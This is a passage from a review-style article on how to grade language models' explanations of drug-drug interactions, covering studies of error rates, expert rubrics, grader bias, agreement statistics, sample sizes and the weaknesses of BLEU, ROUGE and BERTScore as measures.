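| Clinical consequence | No dose change needed, because little retapamulin enters the blood | None given for imatinib, but exposure to a test drug, midazolam, tripled |

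The two texts agree only that CYP3A4 is involved. Unlike the reference, the generated text would give a doctor a reason to watch for imatinib toxicity. The reversed account is plausible because CYP3A4 does break down imatinib. A pharmacist who knew this but didn't know that retapamulin is an ointment could easily accept it.

An explanation graded as a match can still swap the two drugs. Perflutren, a contrast agent for heart scans, and nilotinib, a leukemia drug, can both lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat, which raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. The reference explanation attributes this effect to perflutren and the generated one attributes it to nilotinib, but both warn against adding other drugs that have it. Calling this a match is reasonable because the two effects add up, so it matters little which drug is named. But if one drug blocks the enzyme that breaks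 down the other, swapping them makes the explanation false. The grading scheme doesn't separately check which drug affects the other, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

The grades therefore give only a range for the share of wrong explanations, from 1 in 16 to 10 in 16 with one unseen drug and from 4 in 13 to 8 in 13 with two. The lower figures assume that all the explanations graded as related are true, and the upper figures assume that they are all as wrong as the retapamulin text. These limits are also uncertain, because the text about diazoxide and ertugliflozin was graded as irrelevant but probably describes a real interaction.

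### ChatGPT on well-known interactions

A much earlier study found a far lower error rate. In *The Capability of ChatGPT in Predicting and Explaining Common Drug-Drug Interactions*, Juhi, Pipil and colleagues (2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT in February and March 2023 on 40 interacting drug pairs from an earlier comparison of interaction-checking software. For each pair they asked "can I take X and Y together?" and then "why should I not take X and Y together?" Two pharmacologists checked the answers against a standard handbook, *Stockley's Drug Interactions Pocket Companion*, and agreed on a grade.

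ChatGPT answered 39 of the 40 questions correctly in each round. The two errors seem to concern different drug pairs, because ChatGPT corrected its first-round error in the second round. If so, the one wrong explanation accompanied a right label, a rate of 1 in 39 right labels, or about 2.6%.

This rate is probably too favourable. It was clear from the second question that the drugs should not be taken together, so ChatGPT had the label before it wrote the explanation. All the pairs were known interactions, and many descriptions of them were probably in its training data. The standard for a correct answer was also lenient. Of the 39 correct explanations, the pharmacologists judged only 17 conclusive and 22 inconclusive. An explanation that merely warns of more side effects is hard to mark as wrong, but it gives a reader little to use as evidence.

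Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, cite Juhi and colleagues as finding that 47.5% of ChatGPT's explanations were conclusive. That figure (19 of 40) is for the labels, ChatGPT's answers to the first question of whether the drugs can be taken together. The figure for explanations was 42.5%.

Lee and colleagues tested the free version of GPT-5 in October 2025. They used an AI tool to create 40 fictional surgical cases, which an anesthesiologist reviewed, and ran each case twice. To count as correct, a response had to identify every important interaction listed in the Lexicomp database and give suitable advice. GPT-5 met this standard in 76 of 80 responses.

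In all four failures, GPT-5 recognized at least one major interaction, so a yes-or-no score would have been 80 out of 80. In one, it left out details of how to manage the interaction. In two others, it missed an effect, such as the added fall in blood pressure from duloxetine with morphine. In the fourth, it correctly labeled fluoxetine with methadone as a problem but left out a mechanism, fluoxetine's effect on the breakdown of methadone. Lee and colleagues did not grade the mechanism separately in the other 76 responses, so their result doesn't show that 95% of GPT-5's explanations were right.

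### A separate score for the mechanism

Doctors usually have to work out which of a patient's drugs are interacting. Ordak, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, gave four models the histories of 20 patients from published case reports. Doctors had diagnosed and treated a drug interaction in each patient. The models, tested in May 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Advanced 2.0 and DeepSeek V2.5.

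Each model had to recognize the interaction from the symptoms and drug list, propose how to manage it, explain its mechanism and cite sources. Specialists in clinical pharmacotherapy from the research team scored each of the four parts from 0 to 10. For the mechanism, they compared the model's explanation with the one in the case report. Ordak and colleagues chart the average scores and state in the text which differences were statistically significant.

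| Task | Differences between models | Differences within a model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Gemini below ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek | No model scored significantly lower on this than on another task |
| Management | None reported | ChatGPT-4o's lowest score; below recognition for ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini |
| Mechanism | Gemini below the other three | Not significantly different from recognition for any model |
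| Sources | ChatGPT-4o above the other three | DeepSeek's lowest score; below recognition for Gemini and below mechanism for ChatGPT-3.5 |

These results suggest that the models explained interactions about as well as they recognized them, but did worse at managing them and citing sources. With only 20 cases, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between how well the models recognized interactions and how well they explained the mechanisms.

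Similar averages also don't show how often a right label came with a wrong explanation. Suppose a model recognizes 16 of the 20 interactions and correctly explains 16. If it failed on the same four both times, every interaction it recognized has a correct explanation, but if it failed on a different four each time, four of the 16 recognized interactions have wrong explanations. Ordak and colleagues report results only for each task, so their study doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

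A response can earn points on the 0–10 scale without identifying the interaction. In one case, an eight-year-old boy's face flushed after he took a steroid syrup containing alcohol and then received the antibiotic ceftriaxone. His doctors eventually diagnosed a reaction between the antibiotic and the alcohol. ChatGPT-3.5's answer was pneumonia, with an allergy to ceftriaxone as a second possibility. That answer scored 3 out of 10 even though it missed the interaction.

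DeepSeek scored significantly lower on its sources than on its mechanisms, so some of its correct explanations may have cited papers that were outdated or did not exist.

### More recent studies of labels

Several newer studies tested how well models identify interactions but didn't grade any explanations. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B on 750 cases they had written and three clinical pharmacists had reviewed. The models were right 82–87% of the time when picking which of two drugs interacts with a third, and 69–80% of the time when finding the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. The prompts required a single letter or a short structured answer.

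For *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (2026), Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues gave GPT-5 the drug lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025 and asked it to report only major or contraindicated interactions. They saved the full responses, including the pharmacological reasoning, but scored only the severity labels, using the UpToDate interaction checker as the reference.

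GPT-5 raised 726 alerts. UpToDate gave one of its two most serious ratings to 80 of them and listed no interaction for 349. Among the 84 patients whom Ceylan and colleagues counted as having a serious interaction, GPT-5 and UpToDate agreed in 65.5% on whether it was major or contraindicated. The paper also reports that the median patient had no interactions in UpToDate, which can't be true if 84 of the 101 patients had a serious one.

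Ceylan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-5 can produce "clinically interpretable explanations". Their results can't show whether those explanations were right. That matters most for the 349 alerts with no interaction listed in UpToDate, since any explanation for them described either a real interaction that UpToDate omits or one that doesn't exist.

In *ColdDDI*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent label results for new drugs. They tested models on drug pairs in which neither drug's interactions had appeared in the training data. A small fine-tuned language model found 89–93% of the interactions when a biomedical database listed an enzyme, transporter or target that the two drugs share, but only 40–62% when it listed none. About two-thirds of the interactions in the full dataset had no such link.

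Liang and colleagues scored this model by the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", so it produced no explanations to grade. But their results suggest that wrong explanations are most likely when the database lists no link between two drugs. A model can still correctly answer "yes" for such a pair, but it has no listed link to cite, such as a shared enzyme, which would often be the right explanation.

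### Right answers with flawed reasoning elsewhere in medicine

Researchers studying medical diagnosis have looked more directly for right answers with wrong explanations. In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a medical image. They ran the tests in October 2023 and March 2024. In separate sections, GPT-4V had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason to an answer. Nine physicians graded the sections for questions in their own specialties, with access to the official answers and explanations.

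GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the physicians did without looking anything up. But 35.5% of those correct answers came with a flaw in at least one section of the explanation. In one case, GPT-4V picked the right diagnosis without giving a sound reason to rule out another condition with similar effects on the pupils but a very different cause.

Most of the flaws were in the image descriptions, which have no equivalent in a question about two named drugs. Among the right answers, 8.9% had a flaw in the medical knowledge and 12.4% had one in the reasoning. Depending on how much these groups overlap, 12% to 21% of right answers had at least one of the two. This range is a better comparison for drug interactions than 35.5%.

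The highest rate comes second-hand from *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It describes a rheumatoid arthritis study in which a model made the right diagnosis 95% of the time, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its written reasoning. If both percentages refer to the same cases, at least 63% of cases had a right diagnosis and an incorrect step, since only 5% had a wrong diagnosis. That is about two-thirds of the right diagnoses.

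Newer studies have replaced most expert grading with a model judge, a language model that grades another model's text. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested open models, including Qwen3-14B, on the Spanish exam for specialist medical training. The models had to give a reason for rejecting each wrong option, and the judge marked 11–21% of those reasons as wrong. One model, for example, rejected an option by claiming that pulmonary fibrosis does not cause clubbed fingers, although the disease is a well-known cause.

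The models' confidence was about as high for right answers that relied on a wrong reason as for right answers with sound reasons, so it did not help identify the wrong reasons. The judge also made mistakes. In one case it marked a reason as wrong for three of four models, although the physician who wrote the reference had given the same reason.

The opposite combination, good reasoning with a wrong answer, is also common. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. The models had to request test results before making a diagnosis and proposing treatment. They averaged 56% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 1,008 pieces of reasoning from the 17 models that showed theirs in full, rating 91% as high quality and finding errors in 8.8%. One of the researchers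 checked 50 of these pieces.

That error rate is low partly because Braitsch and colleagues left out missed findings, incomplete investigations and wrong diagnoses, which other parts of their scoring already covered. They also do not report how many of the errors accompanied right answers, so the 8.8% can't be compared with the rate for GPT-4V. But the study shows that a grader can rate reasoning highly even when the model has failed to ask for the test result that mattered.

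### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The table compares the studies whose results allow an estimate of how often a right answer came with a flawed explanation. The ExDDI rows cover only interacting pairs and the three fine-tuned versions.

| Study and model | Answers right | What counted as a flaw | Right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, ExDDI (2024), known drugs | 100% | Explanation did not match the reference | 8% |
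| Sun and colleagues, ExDDI (2024), unseen drugs | 57% | Explanation did not match the reference | 62% |
| Juhi and colleagues, ChatGPT (early 2023) | 98% | Explanation judged incorrect | About 3% |
| Jin and colleagues, GPT-4V (2023–24) | 82% | Flaw in any of three sections | 36% |
| Arthritis study described in *Reasoning4Sciences* | 95% | Any clinically incorrect step | At least 66% |

In every study, some right answers came with flawed explanations, and accuracy alone was not enough to work out how many. ChatGPT and the arthritis model both answered at least 95% of their questions correctly, but ChatGPT's rate of flawed explanations was about 3% and the arthritis model's was at least 66%.

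Much of that difference may come from whether the researchers counted wrong steps or wrong explanations. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that about 90% of the reasoning steps written by leading medical models agree with established knowledge. If each step has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a ten-step explanation has a 65% chance of containing at least one wrong step. A typical drug-interaction explanation makes only about five claims, so it has fewer chances to go wrong, and a vague one has fewer still.

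The rate of wrong explanations that a study reports also depends on its graders and their task. In Jin and colleagues' study, physicians who answered more of the questions correctly themselves also tended to find more flaws in GPT-4V's explanations. A low rate can mean that the explanations were good or that the graders missed the errors. The ExDDI graders were asked instead to compare each text with a reference, so a true explanation could count against the model if it differed from the reference, as with diazoxide.

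An average would also depend on how many familiar drugs each study included. In the ExDDI sample, the rate rose from 8% to 62% when the pairs included unseen drugs, with the same models and grading scheme. A study could produce almost any rate between those figures by changing the mix of pairs.

The models are also from different generations. Among the drug-interaction studies that scored explanations separately, the newest model is the May 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, which is well behind the models available in late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes about well-known pairs like those Juhi and colleagues used. But they too have little information to work from when a drug is new and nobody has described its interactions, so a low error rate on well-known pairs would be weak evidence that their explanations for new ones can be trusted.

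## How should experts grade explanations?

The grade "related" covered both true and false explanations, so the ExDDI sample gave only a wide range for the share that were wrong. Grading more pairs the same way would not have narrowed that range.

### One question for each claim

A rubric is a written set of questions and permitted answers that every grader uses. The table gives five questions for a drug-interaction rubric, with likely answers for the explanation that reversed the interaction between imatinib and retapamulin.

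| Item | Question for the grader | Retapamulin explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Is the named enzyme, transporter or shared effect involved in this interaction? | Yes, CYP3A4 |
| Direction | Does the text have the right drug acting on the other? | No, reversed |
| Consequence | Is the stated effect on drug levels or on the patient true? | No, the wrong drug's level rises |
| Support | Do the cited sources or data exist and bear out the text? | No, the figures come from a study of tablets, and retapamulin is an ointment |
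| Important omission | Does the text leave out a fact that would change what a reader does? | Yes, little retapamulin enters the blood |

An explanation is correct if the first three answers are all yes. Support and omissions need their own scores, because a true explanation can still fail on either.

Graders also need two answers besides yes and no: "not stated," for a text that only warns of more side effects, and "unsettled," for pairs like simvastatin and cyclosporine, whose mechanism pharmacologists don't fully understand. If two drugs' effects simply add up, the question about direction doesn't apply.

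If experts can't choose "not stated" when grading, a vague explanation can score higher than a detailed one. In *Physics postgraduate teaching assistants' grading approaches* (2016), most assistants preferred a solution with little reasoning to one whose detailed reasoning revealed two mistakes that cancelled out. The vague solution may have contained the same mistakes, but it gave too little reasoning to show them.

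A single overall score can also hide whether an answer is accurate. In *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025), six pharmacists graded the answers of eight AI systems. Each answer started with 10 points and lost 3 for inaccuracy, 2 for incompleteness, 2 for ignoring the patient's circumstances, and 1 each for muddled logic, wordiness and jargon. An inaccurate answer with no other faults therefore scores 7, the same as an accurate answer that is incomplete and wordy.

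Pornwattanakavee, Leelakanok and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, had pharmacists score chatbot answers separately for correctness, completeness and risk, each from 0 to 2. In March 2025, they asked three chatbots 76 drug questions that members of the public had posted online in Thai. Correctness and risk varied significantly with the type of question, but completeness didn't. The risk scores also drew attention to all three chatbots' dangerous failure to recommend contraception with a medicine that requires it.

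The Thai scores still overlap, because an answer counts as "no risk" only if it is entirely accurate and complete. A harmless omission therefore lowers two scores. "Partially correct" covers any answer with some inaccuracies, so it could apply both to an answer that reverses an interaction and to one that gets a percentage slightly wrong.

Narrow questions can also help graders agree. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a Google project that replaced rating scales with yes-or-no questions about specific features of an answer. Graders then agreed with each other more often. The full list of questions took too long to answer, but a version without the irrelevant ones took about half as long as the rating scales. A rubric for drug interactions is short enough to mostly avoid this problem.

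A yes-or-no format doesn't help much if the question is broad. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 queries that medical staff had sent to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in 2023. Three doctors graded the replies of the centre's physicians and of ChatGPT-3.5. They agreed fairly well on a five-point rating of quality, but poorly on whether a reply contained "any factually wrong information". To answer that question, a doctor had to search the whole reply and decide what counted as an error, and the doctors' comments show that they sometimes counted omissions.

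Unclear criteria are common in this field. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies, five of which didn't define what they were grading. "Usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others. The review recommends giving an example for each score and having graders practise first. For drug interactions, the practice set should include a reversed explanation, a vague one, and a true one that differs from the reference.

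### Hiding whether the label is right

Graders who know that a label is right may be more forgiving of the explanation. Several experiments described here tested this on medical diagnosis, but none on drug interactions.

van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 doctors who supervise trainees to score six written cases. In one, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a clot in the lung. Half the supervisors read that the patient recovered, and the other half that the patient got worse because of an undiagnosed clot. The trainee's reasoning was identical in both versions. Across the six cases, the average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the outcome made the difference between an average pass and an average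 fail.

These supervisors showed the bias despite having been specialists for 19.5 years on average. However, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, which replicates a classic 1988 experiment, cites research suggesting that seniority weakens the bias. The effect also depends on the case. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 doctors rated care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The exception was a case designed to show excellent care. If the same is true of explanations, the bias should matter most for those that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

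A mathematics experiment comes closer to testing the case of a right label with a wrong explanation. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), 195 members of the public graded worked solutions. They spotted flawed reasoning in 80.3% of solutions with a wrong answer and 74.5% of those with a right one. Language models showed this bias more strongly. The two sets of solutions contained different kinds of flaw, so the answer's correctness may not explain the whole gap. When the flaw was a missing step, people did little better than chance, which is one reason to ask experts about omissions separately.

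Researchers can hide from graders whether a label is right by withholding the accepted answer and mixing in explanations that accompany wrong labels, without telling the graders how many there are. This works less well for well-known drug pairs, because an expert already knows the answer. Hiding the label itself is harder, because the explanation usually reveals it even after the word "interaction" is deleted.

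Researchers can also plant errors by swapping the two drugs in some correct explanations. If graders catch 16 of 20 planted reversals, they probably miss about a fifth of the real ones too, assuming the real ones are equally easy to spot. To measure how much graders' beliefs about the labels bias their grades, researchers could give two groups the same explanations and tell one group that the labels are right and the other that they are wrong.

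Graders should form their own view of each drug pair before they read the generated text. The Thai pharmacists looked up the answers in reference works before anyone questioned the chatbots. Showing graders only the reference explanation is riskier, because they may mark down a true explanation that describes a different mechanism, as probably happened with diazoxide and ertugliflozin.

Graders still need the label, but only to judge whether the explanation supports it. They can do this in a second pass, after their first grades are final.

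### Hiding which model wrote the text

Krichevsky and colleagues removed phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and showed three doctors each pair of replies in random order, labelled A and B. The doctors still identified ChatGPT's reply in at least 98.6% of cases. Length was an obvious clue, with a median of 186 words for ChatGPT and 77 for the physicians. Recognizing ChatGPT's replies could affect the doctors' grades because, as Krichevsky and colleagues note, people may be biased against medical advice labelled as AI-generated. The three doctors had also co-written the study, so they had a stake in its result.

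It is easier to hide which model wrote an explanation. Researchers can ask every model for two sentences in the same format, show graders the explanations one at a time, and ask them afterwards to guess the source, as Krichevsky and colleagues did.

A vague score is uninformative even when raters don't know which model wrote each explanation. In *RexDrug* (2026), which studies a model that extracts drug combinations from medical texts, two medical graduate students rated anonymous reasoning from that model and from GPT-4o. They scored each explanation from 0 to 5 on four qualities, and the model with the higher average for a quality won that comparison. Under this method, a model can win with an average of 2.5 against 2 even if its reasoning is seriously wrong.

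### Measuring agreement

When most explanations are correct, two graders can agree on most of them and still disagree about which ones are wrong. Suppose they grade 100 explanations as follows.

| | Grader B: correct | Grader B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: correct** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **Grader A: wrong** | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| **Total** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85%. But if each had accepted the same number of explanations at random, they would both have said "correct" 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% of the time and "wrong" 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56% of the time. Chance alone would produce 78.12% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders filled:

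$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.7812}{1 - 0.7812} \approx 0.31$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. If about half the explanations had been wrong, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70.

Two graders can report similar error rates but disagree about which explanations are wrong. Of 100 explanations, grader A finds 12 wrong and grader B finds 13, but they agree on only five. The error rate is 5% if a study counts only those five, and 20% if it counts every explanation that either grader rejected. The way a study settles disagreements can therefore change its result fourfold.

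Liang and colleagues used a good procedure to check the mechanism categories in their ColdDDI data. Two outside graders with graduate training in pharmacology classified 500 drug pairs without seeing each other's answers or the automatic ones. They were to discuss any disagreements, and a senior expert would decide any they couldn't resolve. The graders initially disagreed on at least one of two questions for 68 of the pairs.

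The experts judged whether each interaction was pharmacokinetic or pharmacodynamic, and agreed on 92.2% of drug pairs, with a kappa of 0.84. They also judged whether an enzyme, transporter or target that both drugs share causes the interaction. Agreement on this second question was slightly higher, at 92.8%, but kappa was lower, at 0.81, because the answer was "no" for about three-quarters of the pairs.

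Researchers should calculate kappa separately for each claim, using the grades given before any discussion. Pornwattanakavee and colleagues also used discussion and a third reviewer, but they don't report how often the pharmacists agreed beforehand. The third expert should be free to call a claim unsettled, since forcing a verdict would hide uncertainty about the pharmacology.

Cohen's kappa is for two graders who both grade every item. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more graders, missing grades and ordered scales, where grades of 4 and 5 disagree less than grades of 1 and 5. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 explanations above, alpha is 0.32, almost the same as kappa.

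With three graders, Krichevsky and colleagues used alpha. They treated values of at least 0.8 as reliable and values below 0.667 as insufficient.

| Question in the Hannover study | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Which reply is better? | 0.94 |
| Quality of information, 1 to 5 | 0.79 |
| Any factually wrong information? | 0.49 |
| Quality of language, 1 to 5 | −0.16 |

The two highest agreement values need careful interpretation because the doctors nearly always recognized ChatGPT and nearly always preferred the physician's reply. Graders who recognize a source and share a low opinion of it can agree without checking the pharmacology, so high agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right.

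### How many explanations to grade

Each trained version of ExDDI matched the reference for 11 of 12 correctly predicted interactions between known drugs, or 92%. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval is about 62% to nearly 100%.

A sample with no errors can mislead in the same way. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* explanations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% for 20 explanations gives

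$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

An error rate of about 14% is therefore still plausible after 20 correct explanations in a row. The Thai study had only four questions per category. ChatGPT-4o answered all four on adverse effects fully correctly, but by the same calculation its error rate on such questions could be as high as 53%.

To estimate an error rate of around 10% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a study needs

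$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.03^2} \approx 385$$

explanations. A margin of 5 points would need only 139. Published studies usually aim for less precision or have a different goal. Pornwattanakavee and colleagues calculated that they needed 53 questions for a margin of 10 points with 90% confidence. The Hannover calculation called for 67 queries, enough to detect a medium-sized difference in quality between the two sources. For an error rate, that is a small sample. The most experienced doctor found errors in 39 of ChatGPT's 70 replies, which gives an interval of roughly 43% to 68%.

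A study that measures how often a correct label comes with a wrong explanation needs all 385 of its explanations to accompany correct labels. The trained versions of ExDDI detected 57% of interactions involving unseen drugs, so a study of such pairs would need to start with nearly 680 interactions to get 385 correct labels.

The explanations should also be independent of one another. Explanations of five drug pairs that share one DDInter description aren't independent, and neither were the explanations that ExDDI's three versions gave for the same pair. If the sample consisted of such groups of five, and errors within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the study would need three times as many explanations to match the precision of an independent sample.

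### What expert time buys

If two graders each spent five minutes on every explanation, grading 385 explanations would take them 64 hours in total. Looking up the answers beforehand could take longer. Krichevsky and colleagues estimate that a physician typically spent 30 to 120 minutes answering a query, although they didn't time it and most queries concerned a particular patient. At 30 minutes per pair, preparing 385 answers would take more than 190 hours. Li and colleagues paid their pharmacists market rates, while the two ColdDDI graders volunteered.

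The Hannover study suggests what extra expertise can add. The table shows, for each source, how many of its 70 replies each doctor thought contained an error.

| Grader's experience | ChatGPT's replies | Physicians' replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 | 4 |
| 4 years | 23 | 5 |
| 23 years | 39 | 12 |

The most experienced doctor found somewhat more errors than the other doctors did in ChatGPT's replies, but at least twice as many as they did in the physicians' replies. One of ChatGPT's worst errors was describing tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative that might interact with the opioid hydromorphone. Anyone with a reference book could catch that error. The physicians' worst errors were omissions, which graders can notice only if they know which warnings belong there. One example was not mentioning that ramipril and potassium together can raise blood potassium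 to a dangerous level.

If newer models make fewer crude errors, a larger share of the remaining errors will probably be of this second kind, and grading will depend more on expertise. But the study had no independent list of errors, so the most experienced doctor may simply have been stricter.

Researchers can save money by having trained junior graders check simple facts, such as whether a drug blocks a given enzyme. Judging whether that fact explains the interaction is harder. For 131 of the ColdDDI pairs, the database listed an enzyme or transporter that both drugs share, in roles that could produce an interaction. A grader who only looked up the enzyme or transporter would have accepted all 131, but the experts rejected it as the clear cause in 29.

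## What does similarity to a reference explanation show?

Experts can grade a few hundred explanations, but the easiest of ExDDI's three test settings alone has about 45,000 drug pairs. At this scale, researchers usually have a program score how similar each generated explanation is to a reference explanation. These scores, called reference-based metrics, are easy to compute and repeatable, but a false explanation can score higher than a true one.

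### How the scores work

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, introduced the metric of that name in 2002 for machine translation, as a quick substitute for human graders. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here p<sub>n</sub> is the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score of a text shorter than the reference.

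*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a similar family of metrics for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words. Researchers often report them as an F1 score, which takes the length of both texts into account:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{2 \times \text{shared n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in generated text} + \text{n-grams in reference}}$$

ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Its formula is the same, except that the length of that series replaces the number of shared n-grams, and the two texts' word counts go in the denominator.

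BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. As *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) explains, it relies on BERT, a language model that turns each word into a vector reflecting its context. For each of the *m* words in the generated text, the program finds the reference word with the most similar vector, then averages the similarities:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\,\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{y}_j)$$

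The vectors **x** represent the generated text and the vectors **y** represent the reference. Swapping the two texts in the calculation gives R, and BERTScore is usually 2PR/(P + R). All five metrics are still reported, for example in *MedErrBench* (2026), a test of how well models find and correct errors in medical texts.

Suppose the reference explanation is "clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 and raises simvastatin levels." The table scores four possible explanations against it.

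| Generated explanation | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simvastatin inhibits CYP3A4 and raises clarithromycin levels | No | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4 and lowers simvastatin levels | No | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Simvastatin levels rise because clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4 | Yes | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0 |
| The antibiotic blocks the enzyme that breaks down the statin, so more of it stays in the blood | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

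The reversed explanation has the same seven words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 1.0. Three of its six adjacent word pairs also appear in the reference ("inhibits CYP3A4," "CYP3A4 and," and "and raises"), so its ROUGE-2 is 0.5. The longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order is "inhibits CYP3A4 and raises levels," five words out of seven, so its ROUGE-L is 0.71. Both false explanations score higher than both true ones on every metric in the table.

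BERTScore should score the true explanations higher, because "blocks" and "inhibits" have similar vectors. But "raises" and "lowers" also tend to have similar vectors, since they appear in similar sentences. The reversed explanation would still score highly, because every word in it also appears in the reference. Its score would fall slightly below 1 because the words' contexts have changed, but the calculation doesn't check which drug is the inhibitor.

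Swapping the two drug names affects ROUGE scores even less in a longer explanation. If a 40-word text mentions each drug once, the swap leaves ROUGE-1 at 1.0 and changes at most four of the 39 pairs of adjacent words, so ROUGE-2 is still about 0.90.

### What a score of 0.94 means

Sun and colleagues scored ExDDI with BLEU and the three ROUGE metrics. The table gives BLEU for the detailed DDInter texts.

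| Version of ExDDI | Both drugs known | One unseen | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fine-tuned versions | 0.94 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.23–0.24 |
| Copying the nearest pair | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The models may score 0.94 just by choosing the right stock text, so the score doesn't show that they can write good pharmacology. In the training set, an average of 17 interacting pairs share each explanation. For a new pair of drugs that both appear in the training set, the correct text often appears there too, word for word. Copying the text from the nearest pair gets a BLEU of 0.57. When neither drug appears in the training set, copying does slightly better than the trained models.

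An experiment with another system supports this reading. *PKAG-DDI* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to describe interactions using a component that first predicts each drug's role, such as "CYP450 3A4 inhibitor." When both drugs were unseen, ROUGE-L was 0.62 on the short texts from MecDDI. Supplying the correct roles raised it above 0.99. The roles almost completely determined the wording, so the score mainly measured whether the system had predicted the right roles. This was less true of DDInter's longer texts, where the correct roles raised ROUGE-L only from 0.44 to 0.57.

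Non-interacting pairs could also inflate ExDDI's text scores. They make up half the data, and their template explanations all end with the same nine-word sentence. Sun and colleagues report one text score per setting without saying whether it includes these pairs. It probably does, since they trained the models to write the template and report no separate score for interacting pairs.

The template isn't needed to explain the high scores for familiar drugs. Wang and colleagues built their DDInter data from recorded interactions, and their system still reached a ROUGE-L of 0.92 when both drugs were known. The template could matter more for unseen drugs, because a model can reproduce the template's fixed wording without using any information about either drug.

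Five of Sun and colleagues' published examples illustrate this. The ROUGE-1 scores below are based on word counts that ignore capitals and punctuation.

| Drug pair | Generated explanation | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perflutren and nilotinib | Attributes a shared heart-rhythm effect to the other drug | 0.86 |
| Naloxegol and sucralfate (no interaction) | Describes one drug wrongly | 0.73 |
| Phenelzine and regadenoson (no interaction) | Describes both drugs wrongly | 0.36 |
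| Imatinib and retapamulin | Reverses the interaction | 0.33 |
| Diazoxide and ertugliflozin | Gives a different mechanism from the reference | 0.27 |

Phenelzine is an antidepressant and doctors use regadenoson in heart scans, but the text on this pair describes them as a cream for joint pain and a leukemia drug. It still outscores the retapamulin and diazoxide texts, because nine of the 17 words it shares with the reference come from the template's last sentence. The diazoxide text scores lowest, although the mechanism it describes is probably correct. Most of the words it shares with its reference are ones like "of," "and" and "may."

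An average score also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An average BLEU of about 0.5 could mean that every explanation is half right, or that half are perfect and the rest are about something else. The second is more likely with stock texts.

### Turning an explanation into an interaction type

Sun and colleagues also scored the interaction type that each explanation described, which depends less on exact wording.

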